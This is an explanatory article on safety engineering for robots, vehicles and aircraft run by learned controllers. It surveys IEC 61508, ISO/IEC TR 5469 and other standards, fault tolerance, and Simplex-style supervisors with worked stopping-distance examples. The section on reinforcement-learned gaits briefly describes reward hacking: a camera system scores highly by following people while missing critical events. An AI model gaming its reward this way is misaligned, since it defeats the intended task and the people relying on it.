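# Safety assurance for robots and vehicles with learned controllers: standards, fault tolerance and proof

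## What safety engineering asks of any controller

Safety assurance is the work of showing that a machine's risk to people is acceptably low, both before it goes into use and while it is in use. Engineers developed its methods for reactors, railways, aircraft and factory machinery, and the methods have a good record. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), at the 2022 fatality rate for commercial jets, a person could fly every day for roughly 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

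Those methods assumed that engineers had specified the controller, could inspect it and rarely changed it. A growing number of robots, vehicles and aircraft instead use learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data or by trial and error rather than from written rules. Standards bodies, control theorists and roboticists disagree about how much of the older methods still applies and what should replace the rest.

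### The control loop and the harm it can do

Any such machine runs a loop. Sensors (cameras, joint encoders, a gyroscope) measure the machine and its surroundings. The controller turns the measurements into a command, and actuators such as motors, brakes and valves turn the command into force. The force moves the physical plant, the engineers' term for the thing under control, such as an arm, a car or an airframe. The sensors then measure the result, and the loop repeats many times a second. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems, calls the plant the "equipment under control" and the controller the "control system". *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) explains that the control system takes in signals from the process or an operator and generates the outputs that make the equipment behave as desired.

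An error in a control loop produces physical motion, which can't be undone the way a misfiled email can. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) labels this danger "misdirected energy" on its diagram of the loop. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that such errors are irreversible and that a mistake early in the chain corrupts everything downstream. Its example is an autonomous taxi that dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The perception software misclassified the situation, and the planner then began to pull over when the car should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is a sensible response to many collisions, and nothing in the planner's input showed that it was the wrong response to this one.

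ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions, takes most of its standard safety terms from IEC 61508. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Harm is injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that may result in harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In Lundteigen's example of a washing machine, the rotating drum and the water are hazards, and someone opening the door mid-cycle is the hazardous event. The outcome ranges from a wet floor to crushed fingers.

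A safety function is meant to bring a machine to a safe state, or keep it there, when a specific hazardous event threatens. A safe state is a condition of the machine in which the hazard no longer threatens anyone. For the washing machine, the safety function could be an interlock that stops the drum when the door opens, and the safe state is the stationary drum. For a factory arm, the usual safety function is a protective stop, which halts the arm when a sensor detects a person inside the fence. Someone has to name the specific hazardous event before anyone can design the safety function.

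The National Academies committee considers a system safe once its risk falls below what society will tolerate in that setting, even if some risk remains. The same aircraft can therefore face different thresholds in airline and military service.

In a chemical plant, the control system and the safety system are usually separate, so a mistake in the first need not disable the second. That separation is not always possible. Lundteigen points out that where safety depends on a control function running continuously, as in much machinery and railway signalling, the control function itself falls under the safety standard. This is clearly the case for a walking robot, because the controller that makes it walk also keeps it from falling on a bystander.

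### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineering uses the words fault, error and failure for successive steps. In the standard account, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, a failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, and it can lie dormant for years. Suppose a braking routine for icy roads contains a wrong sign. This fault has no effect until the first freezing morning, when the routine runs and computes the wrong brake force. The wrong brake force is the error, and the failure occurs when the car does not slow down. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* adds that the chain continues, because the failure of one component is a fault for the larger system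 around it.

Avižienis and colleagues write that a system can fail either because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe its intended function. IEC 61508 treats an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct" one, which assumes that the correct value is known. That value is easy to state for a pressure reading, but nobody can state the theoretically correct joint angle for a gripper reaching into a pile of crumpled laundry.

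Engineers also sort failures by where they come from. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable moment because something in the hardware has degraded. Single events are unpredictable but the rate often is not, and this, as the definition in the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* notes, is what makes probability calculations possible. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design flaw, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures removes it. A fresh circuit board cures the random kind. Put a fresh board under flawed software and the same failure returns as soon as the same conditions do. (The boundary is less crisp than the standard suggests. On a safety engineers' mailing list, Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, called the definition of random failure incomplete and offered the case of stray photons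 that flip a bit in memory.)

The flaws of a learned controller are mostly systematic. The trained network usually computes a fixed function, so the same input gives the same output on every robot in the fleet. Its behavior can look random from outside because it never receives exactly the same input twice. Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures and Proability*, names hazard analysis and a specification that includes the resulting safety measures as a main instrument against systematic failures.

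### How rarely a safety function may fail

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that runs continuously, such as balancing or steering, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The last column converts these hourly rates using 8,760 hours per year.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One dangerous failure per |
|---|---|---|
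| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 machine-years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 machine-years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 machine-years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 machine-years |

A machine-year here means one machine running continuously for a year. Even these low failure rates add up across a fleet. Ten thousand robots running continuously accumulate 87.6 million hours a year, so at the highest failure rate SIL 3 allows, the fleet would have about nine dangerous failures annually. The National Academies committee suggests SIL 1 for traffic lights at a junction and SIL 4 for an airliner's electronic flight controls. Lundteigen reports that some industries exclude SIL 4 as unrealistic to build and operate, while railway signalling relies on it.

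Each level applies to one safety function, not to the whole machine. The hourly figure omits some types of failure and rests on uncertain data and models. Nobody has a good formula for the probability that a programmer misread a requirement, so each level also sets rules for the hardware architecture, software methods, tools and procedures. For example, automated checking of the error-prone parts of a programming language is highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4 but carries no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2. Roughly, the hourly figure covers random failures and the rules cover systematic ones, and learned controllers cause problems mainly with the rules.

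### Stability, fault tolerance and stated limits

Stability, the oldest requirement in control engineering, long predates learned controllers. It means that disturbances die out. A balancing robot with a stable controller sways when shoved, then corrects itself and settles. With an unstable controller, each correction overshoots by more than the last until the robot falls. Delay is a common cause of instability, because a late correction may push the wrong way. When the controller is a set of equations, engineers can often prove stability, typically by finding an energy-like quantity (a Lyapunov function) that decreases along every trajectory. Stability alone does not make a machine safe, because a stable robot arm can still settle into a position where someone's hand is.

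Fault tolerance means avoiding service failures when faults are present. The simplest form is fail-safe design, in which a machine responds to a fault by going to a safe state, usually by stopping. This works for a power press, but an aircraft at cruising altitude cannot stop, a car in the fast lane should not, and a humanoid robot falls over if it cuts power to its motors. Such machines need to be fail-operational, meaning they can keep working safely after a fault, perhaps in a degraded mode with less speed or range.

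Controllers usually tolerate faults through redundancy. Several channels do the same job, so if one fails, the others can carry on or outvote it. This works well against random hardware failures, because two healthy components seldom fail at the same time. Identical copies don't protect against a design flaw, because they share it and can all fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and try to prevent it by making the channels different from one another, which they call diversity. For learned components, Egawa and Mariani list separate teams and labelling rules, and different training data, sensors and hardware. It is harder to establish whether networks built this way fail independently.

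The machine must also stay within stated limits. A motor has a rated load and temperature. A vehicle has an operational design domain, meaning the conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic in which it is meant to work, such as dry freeways in daylight. Evidence gathered during design holds only where the real surroundings resemble the ones the designers considered. A thermometer can check whether a motor is within its temperature rating, but no comparable instrument exists for checking whether streets are like the ones in the training data.

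### Three kinds of learned controller

Legged robots commonly learn to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation. Engineers write a reward function, a score that rises when the robot matches the requested speed and drops when it falls, jerks or wastes energy. Thousands of simulated copies of the robot try different actions, and an algorithm adjusts a neural network to favour the actions that scored well. The engineers vary friction, mass and motor strength between copies so that the gait does not depend on the peculiarities of one simulator. The result is a control law, often quite a small network, that maps observed states (joint angles, body tilt) to actions. A typical weakness of such controllers is reward hacking, which means earning a high score without behaving as intended. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of a camera system rewarded for detecting people, which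 can score highly by following people with its sensors while missing critical events elsewhere.

Robots more often learn manipulation by copying people. A person repeatedly steers the arm by remote control through a task, such as folding a towel, while a computer records the camera images and the person's commands. Training then fits a network to predict the command from the image. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no reward function or simulator. But small prediction errors move the arm into positions that no demonstrator visited, and because the training data don't cover those positions, the next error tends to be larger.

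A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a learned controller that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot motion. Developers usually start from a large network already trained on images and text from the internet and train it further on robot demonstrations. They hope the robot will manage objects and requests that no demonstration covered. The National Academies committee observes that pre-trained models in general have a much wider scope than earlier systems, and that the environments they will meet are correspondingly harder to characterise from a safety perspective.

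### The missing evidence

An assessor can trace a conventional safety function through documents that specify it in increasing detail. Lundteigen's example starts with the requirement that the software shall trip the reactor on high pressure. At the next level, the pressure signal enters through a safety input module and the shutdown logic runs in a particular safety controller. Below that, the signal comes from transmitter PT-101, at node 3, rack 1, card 2, channel 5, and the command goes to valve XV-101. The logic is a diagram or a few lines of structured text. Testers then work back up, checking each level against the document that defined it.

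A learned controller lacks the written specification from which requirements would normally be traced. According to TR 5469, the choice of training data and the loss function, which scores the network's mistakes, take the place of a specification. The walking robot has a reward function, which scores its behaviour but does not list requirements. For the towel-folding arm, the specification amounts to "do roughly what the operators did". With a VLA model, part of the requirement arrives only when a user speaks to the robot, long after the safety assessment has ended.

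Learned controllers also lack logic that engineers can review. An engineer can step through ordinary code to find out why it produced a given output, but cannot read the numbers inside a trained network that way. The National Academies committee considers it impossible to inspect the internals of a large network for gaps and errors. Traceability is also lost, because there are neither individual requirements nor separable pieces of logic to link them to. In ordinary safety software, each identified risk maps to one or more mitigations, which engineers usually design not to interfere with each other so that they can test each separately. In a network, extra training data meant to fix one hazard can disturb what the network had learned about another.

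Test coverage loses most of its meaning for data-driven systems. In ordinary software, the structure of the code matches the structure of the problem well enough that testers learn something about the cases it handles by exercising every branch. Most data-driven systems lack that correspondence. Processing a single image runs almost every line of a typical network's program, so a tester could report near-complete code coverage after one test and have learned almost nothing. Input coverage is no easier to define, because camera and lidar data have so many dimensions that every input lies far from every other, and developers often train on data collected for another purpose.

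The National Academies committee illustrates the resulting gap by noting that a 5 percent error rate is excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, while critical subsystems must have failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The comparison is rough because the first rate is per image and the second is per hour, and most misread images endanger nobody. But a camera running at ten frames a second produces 36,000 images an hour, so converting both figures to hourly rates widens the gap, unless the rest of the system catches or tolerates nearly every mistake.

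When programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many safety professionals doubted that they could replace hardwired relays. They objected that software was less transparent and harder to verify, that its faults could stay hidden for years, that updates might introduce new ones, and that the development methods were immature. People now raise the same objections to neural networks. Software did win acceptance, with the first publication of IEC 61508 in 1998 as a landmark, partly because it became simpler. For example, one manufacturer's safety controller does not allow loops or parallel execution in structured-text programs that carry a safety integrity level. A network with billions of weights probably has no comparably simple subset.

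A learned controller may still be safer than a hand-written one. Lundteigen allows that training can prepare a system for more situations than its designers first encountered, and a learned gait may recover from stumbles that a hand-written one would not. But the builders of learned controllers cannot show this in the customary way, and they have proposed five replacements. The first is supervision, in which a simple, independent component overrides the untrusted learned controller when danger approaches. The second is a mathematical proof that the controller keeps the machine within safe limits from every state in a stated set. The third is to build safety into the rewards, constraints and data used in training, so that the controller learns to behave safely. The fourth is to run the system for enough hours or miles to put a statistical bound on how often it fails. The fifth is a safety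 case, a structured argument from all the available evidence that the whole system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

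## What the standards say about machine learning

Whichever of these five approaches a manufacturer uses, assessors will compare the result with published standards, and standards committees have only begun to deal with machine learning. Most of their current vocabulary comes from TR 5469, a technical report that ISO and IEC published in 2024. It offers guidance but sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a robot against it. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, mature standards for functional safety (the part of safety that depends on safety functions working correctly) do not yet cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

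IEC 61508 ranks the ways to reduce a risk. Designers should remove the hazard from the design if they can, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on instructions to users. TR 5469 deals with AI in the protective devices. It contains no method for using AI to remove hazards from the design, for example by making an arm too weak to break a finger whatever its controller commands.

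### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 places each use of AI on two scales. The usage level, from A1 to D, describes how directly the AI affects a safety function. The technology class, from I to III, describes how far known methods can show that the AI has the properties a safety function needs. Developers can build and review a class I component under existing functional safety standards. Those standards only partly cover class II components, but developers can identify extra requirements and methods to cover the rest, which they cannot do for class III.

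| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in the safety-related system and can decide automatically | Existing standards | Extra requirements | No known method | No |
| A2 | Runs in the safety-related system without deciding automatically, as in diagnostics | Existing standards | Extra requirements | No known method | No |
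| B1 | Helps only in development, but the resulting function can decide automatically | Existing standards | Extra requirements | No known method | No |
| B2 | Helps only in development, and the resulting function cannot decide automatically | Existing standards | Extra requirements | No known method | No |
| C | Sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Existing standards | Extra requirements | No known method | No |
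| D | Sits outside the safety function and cannot affect it | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards | Possible |

A language model that drafts the code for an emergency stop would probably count as level B1, even though it never runs on the robot. The table treats it much like a network that triggers the stop.

The class depends on the state of engineering knowledge as well as on the component. An unchanged network could move from class III to class II if someone found a way to verify the properties that matter. One product can contain components of different classes. The C++ libraries that execute a neural network can be class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III.

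Only level D allows learning during operation. The introduction to the Bureau of Indian Standards text explains that continuous improvement moves a function away from the behaviour that engineers tested. A robot that adjusts its own weights every night after the day's mistakes therefore has to be at level D. A manufacturer can still retrain the network offline and release a new version through a managed change process.

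### Placing a vision-language-action model

A kitchen robot might use a VLA model to clear the table on request, and its developers might rely on the model itself to keep the gripper away from people's hands. This use is level A1, because the model performs the safety function and acts automatically. To claim class II, the developers would have to name the properties the model needs and the methods that demonstrate them, which would be hard for a model that accepts any spoken request in any kitchen. Class III seems more likely, and the table has no known method to apply for level A1 with class III.

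The developers could instead add a separate, conventionally programmed safety controller that stops the arm when a scanner detects someone within reach. The VLA model would then no longer perform the safety function. If it also cannot affect that function, it belongs at level D in the table, where existing standards suffice for any class and the model may even keep learning. This explains much of the appeal of segregation.

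Level D is hard to reach, though, when both controllers act on the same arm. TR 5469's example for this level is a sandbox or hypervisor, software that keeps one program from interfering with another on the same computer. A hypervisor does not stop the VLA model from swinging the arm towards a bystander, which would require the safety controller to act. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, or how often that system has to act, as its example of level C.

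The demand rate can greatly affect how often a protective stop fails. Suppose the stop fails on one demand in a thousand, independently each time. It would then fail about once in 19 years with one demand a week, but about every six weeks with one demand an hour. A learned controller that triggers the stop too often can therefore use up the safety margin even if the stop performs exactly as certified.

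If the VLA model belongs at level C rather than level D, its class matters, and the developers have no accepted method for class III. To justify level D, they must therefore show that the safety controller can handle any commands the model could issue, however often it issues them. TR 5469 requires "sufficient segregation and behaviour control" at level D but sets no numerical threshold, so two competent assessors could assign the same robot to different levels.

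### Three architectures around a learned component

TR 5469 describes three ways to arrange a system so that it tolerates a learned component's mistakes, and designers may combine them. In one, a monitor watches the learned component and hands control to a non-AI backup function when it detects trouble. The backup may be a simpler controller or just a switch that cuts the power.

The monitor can check inputs, outputs or the network's internal state. An input monitor checks for data unlike the training data. Simple limits on each measurement are seldom enough, because every value can be normal while the combination is new. An output monitor checks the commands, so it can catch a bad one whatever its cause. Monitoring the network's own confidence is riskier, since classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. For a moving machine, the monitor must also act early enough for the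 backup to reach a safe state. If the monitor itself uses AI, its developers have to justify its independence from the component it monitors.

Another arrangement leaves the learned component in charge but limits what it can do. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, engineers sometimes call this a safety cage. The simplest cage clips each command to a fixed range. If the range is too tight, the learned component merely reproduces the limiter's behaviour, and there is no longer any reason to use learning.

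Fixed ranges also work poorly for dynamic systems, because the danger depends on the machine's state. A steering angle that is harmless at walking pace can roll a van at motorway speed. TR 5469 therefore points to barrier functions, a technique from control theory that identifies a region of states the system will not leave as long as its inputs stay within stated bounds. These regions tend to be conservative, and the technique does not steer the machine back towards safer states. TR 5469 suggests triggering a stabilising backup controller when the machine reaches the edge of the region.

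The remaining architecture is redundancy, in which a voter or an averaging step combines the outputs of several learned components. Developers can vary the data, the hardware and the way they formulate the problem. The Bureau of Indian Standards text leaves open how much models trained under the same conditions differ in performance, and whether a measure of diversity helps in choosing which ones to combine. It allows developers to use simulation to support an argument that redundant networks have no common cause of failure, but this support is weak because a simulation tests only the situations that somebody put into it.

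Statistical evaluation can accompany any of these architectures. TR 5469 states that testing a network gives a confidence interval for its error rate, not a hard upper bound, and that the interval holds only if the test data sufficiently resemble the data in service. It also mentions statistical evidence as part of the justification for both class II and class III. This seems inconsistent with the table, in which class III has no known method for reducing risk sufficiently.

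### IEC 61508 before and after its third edition

TR 5469 is meant to be used alongside IEC 61508, and an annex reviews each software technique in the 2010 edition. Most of them carry over, but coding standards, restricted programming languages and static analysis are very difficult to apply to the model itself. They do work on the libraries that execute a network, because those libraries are ordinary code. Formal proof is possible for parts of an AI system but hardly for the whole.

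Traceability depends on how engineers phrase the requirement. A safety goal such as detecting all pedestrians is hard to trace because someone must first list the forms a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair. The Bureau of Indian Standards text contrasts this with existing standards for machinery sensors, which break person detection into measurable parts. For example, a certain number of pixels or measurement samples must return a value within a stated tolerance. Engineers can apply that requirement to a neural network as readily as to a conventional sensor program, though it suits a scanner guarding a doorway better than a camera in a crowded street.

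Sources differ on what the 2010 edition advised about AI. Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, writes that it does not permit AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chipmaker Analog Devices, reports that the standard lists AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and takes no position at SIL 1. Lundteigen explains that "not recommended" is strong advice against a technique, but developers may still use it if they justify it.

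The relevant entry may also be narrower than either account implies. The annex to TR 5469 reproduces it as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", one item in a list of techniques for software architecture. On that reading, the 2010 committee was judging AI as a means of correcting faults and was not considering networks that steer or brake. Analog Devices also quotes a companion passage that describes AI favourably, as an efficient support for supervisory actions in diverse channels.

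The properties that IEC 61508 requires of all safety software are the greater obstacle. Lundteigen lists four that are hard to demonstrate for a trained system: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. A developer who got past the entry on fault correction would still have to demonstrate these, so in practice neural networks were close to banned from SIL 2 functions.

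The third edition replaces this with the classes from TR 5469. The 2025 draft of Part 1, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, applies to class I algorithms, and to class II algorithms only in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover class III algorithms. According to a note in the draft, safety integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs algorithms of any class. Buyers could easily misread this, because when a processor suitable for SIL 3 runs a class III network, the rating covers failures of the processor but not errors in the network's outputs.

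Voting on the final text of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) closes on 13 November 2026, and the catalogue entry still lists the edition as in development. According to the summary of changes, the edition includes a clarification about AI as a "software technology class", and the related requirements on AI, human factors and security are limited to hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance. The summary doesn't reproduce the scope clause, so the draft's treatment of classes II and III could still have changed. Either way, the edition will leave most of the detail on machine learning to other documents.

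Much therefore depends on TS 22440, whose first part is meant to contain requirements, whereas TR 5469 has only guidance. According to the proposal published by BSI, the new standard is needed because existing general standards do not comprehensively address safety-critical AI, which makes it hard for industries to adopt the technology. The German standards body DIN describes Part 1 as covering AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled machines, and AI used as a development tool. Manufacturers are to use it together with the functional safety standard for their field.

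Work on TS 22440 has lagged behind the third edition, which relies on it. ISO and IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024, according to the catalogue Genorma. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to Serbia's standards institute. If the third edition appears before TS 22440, manufacturers will know that class II is admissible but will not have the requirements they need to meet.

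### Robots

Standards for industrial robots concentrate on the functions that limit the damage when the motion program goes wrong. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers robot arms in one part and their integration into a workplace in another. Engineers commonly rate functions such as the protective stop using the performance levels of ISO 13849, which run from a to e. Level d corresponds to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the same range as SIL 2, and level e matches SIL 3. As with SILs, the level also depends on the architecture of the control circuit and on how well it detects its own faults.

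This arrangement suits a learned controller on a fixed arm. The network can plan the motion while a rated stop and a rated speed limit operate outside it, much as in the segregated kitchen robot. The arrangement works less well for a robot that travels, and even less well for one that has to balance. BSI's scope note for a new standard describes the gap in existing ones: ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial environments.

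ISO 13482 originally covered personal care robots, and its revision extends it to service robots in general. Its requirements would apply to a humanoid in a home. For factories, ISO's catalogue lists a separate project on mobile robots, ISO 26058-1, as a working draft. This draft also leaves balancing robots to a separate standard.

ISO 25785-1 covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, according to its ISO catalogue entry, *Robotics*. Cutting the power is therefore not a safe way to stop them. They may have legs or wheels and any number of arms.

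The scope is limited to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It leaves out robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator, robots that people ride or wear, and any use outside industry. A second part is to cover integration, such as fitting a robot into a particular warehouse.

In June 2026, ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft at the start of its consultation, although some web pages describe it as published. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, gives July 2025 as the start of development and three years as the timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028. Until then, a manufacturer who puts a walking robot in a factory has to build a safety argument from standards written for other machines.

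### Road vehicles and aircraft

Carmakers divide the problem among three documents. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the AI components.

A missed pedestrian can fall under any of these standards. ISO 26262 applies if a broken connector blanked the camera. ISO 21448 applies if the camera and software were working but the detector could not make out a wheelchair user at dusk. PAS 8800 covers whether the training data contained enough examples of wheelchair users at dusk and what error rate the detector should have achieved.

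Learned components lack a full specification, so it is hard to distinguish a malfunction from insufficient performance. If a retrained network becomes worse at detecting cyclists, it could be considered a faulty release or a design with a new limitation. This makes ISO 21448 more important, because it doesn't require anyone to find a fault first. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists it among the international standards that already contain AI-related material, including an annex on machine learning.

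The documents are meant to overlap. The contents list of PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) includes a clause on applying ISO 26262 to the development of AI systems. ISO's final draft adds clauses on how AI work connects with safety activities for the whole vehicle and gives an example architecture. PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which needs less international agreement than a full standard, so a committee can publish it sooner and revise it once carmakers have tried it.

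ISO 26262 was slow to acknowledge the issue. In its 2018 blog post Analog Devices found no mention of AI in the edition then in force, although AI was already spreading through new automotive technology. The author guessed that either the industry was confining it to driver assistance or a coming standard on intended functionality would cover it. ISO 21448 became that standard. (UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, takes a different route and centres on a safety case for the whole system.)

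Aviation has moved cautiously. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance for machine learning that assists a human or works in a team with one, leaving more autonomous systems for later. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set out to write a common development process for machine learning in aircraft, under the SAE number ARP6983. Airliners are a demanding test for any such process because a flight control function at the strictest level needs a failure rate too low for any affordable test programme to confirm directly. Engineers have therefore traditionally relied on evidence about how they developed the software, and development is the part that machine learning changes most.

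### What a manufacturer may do, and what remains open

Together, these texts fairly clearly allow a manufacturer to let a learned controller run a machine if conventional safety functions, developed under existing standards, can keep people safe whatever the controller does. A learned component can in principle be used inside a safety function if it qualifies as class II, but the detailed requirements are unfinished. The texts give no accepted way to use a class III component there, or one that continues to learn in service.

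*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, explains that UK authorities expect a manufacturer to show that a product is safe, normally by following standards. Where no standard exists, the manufacturer can argue from first principles. The guidance recommends precaution when the consequences are severe and the uncertainty is large, and it warns that following its advice may not be enough to comply with the law. In the EU, the Machinery Regulation adds duties for certain safety components that learn.

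IET finds no generally agreed norms for good safety practice with AI, and expects developers to use alternative safety arguments instead. This leaves much to the individual assessor's judgment. TR 5469 separates class II from class III by whether suitable methods exist, but includes no test of when a method is good enough. A developer with a promising verification technique has good reason to claim class II, and a cautious assessor can reply that the technique has not been shown to work on networks as large as the developer's.

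Developers of balancing robots cannot avoid this disagreement. They cannot move the learned controller to level D if it also keeps the robot from falling on someone. They can add a simpler balancing controller as a backup, but then they have to show that the backup and the switch to it are safe, instead of the learned controller. Otherwise they have to show that the learned controller belongs in class II, by proof, by the way they trained it, or by its record in operation.

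## Supervise the learned controller and leave it untrusted

Engineers don't need to show that a learned controller is safe if a small, verified supervisor can always override it before it does harm. When the supervisor rejects the learned controller, a simple backup controller takes over. The safety argument then only has to cover the supervisor and the backup, which are small enough to check with existing methods.

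Engineers already build safe machines around parts that they cannot verify. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of an infusion pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify how the patient will behave, and too much morphine could be lethal, so the pump must be safe whatever the patient does. Similarly, an aircraft autopilot certified to Level A, the strictest level for aviation software, may take steering commands from a guidance system that is too complex to certify above Level C.

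In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Lui Sha (2001) had already described a general method for such cases, which uses simple software to control complex software. He questioned the common belief that building several different versions of software makes it more robust, because a team that writes three complex versions can spend only a third of its effort on each. His architecture, Simplex, switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more broadly as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

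Sha illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers can formally verify a slow bubble sort but not a much faster program. A verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not change, add or delete any. When the program finishes, the wrapper checks in one pass that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the program exceeds a time limit, the bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does.

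Commands to a machine are harder to check than a sorted list. As with the gripper in the laundry, the supervisor usually has no correct command to compare with the network's. Sha's solution checks the command's consequences instead. The supervisor predicts the state the command would lead to and rejects the command if the machine might become unstable there. It accepts any other command, even a clumsy one.

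Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the envelope where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

### How Simplex works

Simplex depends on the difference between a state that is acceptable now and a state from which the machine can stay safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints and operational limits. The recoverable set is a smaller set of admissible states. If the machine starts anywhere in this set, the backup controller keeps it there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates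 the difference with a car travelling at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away. The car's state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it can't brake in time to avoid the wall.

For example, a warehouse robot might roll at 1.5 m/s towards a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The backup controller brakes at 3 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.2 s. The robot covers 0.30 m before the brakes act, then takes 0.5 s to stop, over a distance of 1.5²/(2 × 3) = 0.375 m. In the total of 0.7 s, the person walks 1.12 m. The gap must therefore be at least 0.30 + 0.375 + 1.12 m, or about 1.8 m.

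For any speed v, the same calculation gives the gap the robot needs:

d(v) = 0.2v + v²/6 + 1.6(0.2 + v/3)

At 1 m/s this comes to 1.22 m, and at 0.5 m/s to 0.73 m. The recoverable set is every combination of gap and speed where the gap is at least d(v). The robot can keep working when someone comes within 1.8 m, as long as it slows down as they get nearer. If the person keeps walking, they can still bump into the robot, but it will have stopped by then.

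In each control period, the system then goes through four steps:

1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The supervisor uses a model of the machine to predict the state at the end of the period if the actuators carry out that command.
3. If the predicted state is recoverable, the supervisor passes the command on unchanged.
4. If it isn't, the supervisor sends the backup controller's command instead.

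Without the prediction in the second step, the robot can brake too late. Suppose it receives a command every 0.1 s and the gap is now 1.85 m. This state is recoverable, so a rule that checked only the present would leave the learned controller in charge. But the robot and the person approach each other at 3.1 m/s, so the gap at the next check is 1.54 m. If the brakes come on then, the robot will still be moving at about 0.4 m/s when they meet. Instead of predicting each command's effect, a designer can shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the state could move in one period, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes. At constant speed this adds 0.31 m to the smallest recoverable gap, so the robot would switch to braking at about 2.1 m.

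The safety proof for Simplex is short and assumes that the machine starts in a recoverable state. If the supervisor accepts the learned command, the next state is recoverable because the supervisor has just checked that. If it rejects the command, the backup controller keeps the machine within the set of recoverable states. The same reasoning applies in every later period, so the machine never leaves that set. The proof assumes nothing about the learned controller, so it holds even if the learned commands are random or chosen by an attacker.

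Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the supervisor doesn't get harder as the learned controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change that controller. A company that retrains its robots every month would otherwise have to rebuild the safety argument each time.

The proof assumes that the supervisor and backup work. Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify: faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple software, the simple software must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. Engineers can protect the backup from operating system crashes by building it directly into a programmable chip. The proof also relies on an accurate model of the machine. If the floor is wet and the robot brakes at 2 m/s² instead of 3, it needs about 2.4 m to stop from 1.5 m/s,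 and the supervisor will accept commands that it should reject.

### Three ways to build a safety filter

A safety filter is a supervisor that replaces each unsafe command with a safe one, usually the one closest to the original command. Designing a filter mostly means working out which states are recoverable. The formula for the warehouse robot is simple because only its speed and the gap matter, but most machines have many more variables.

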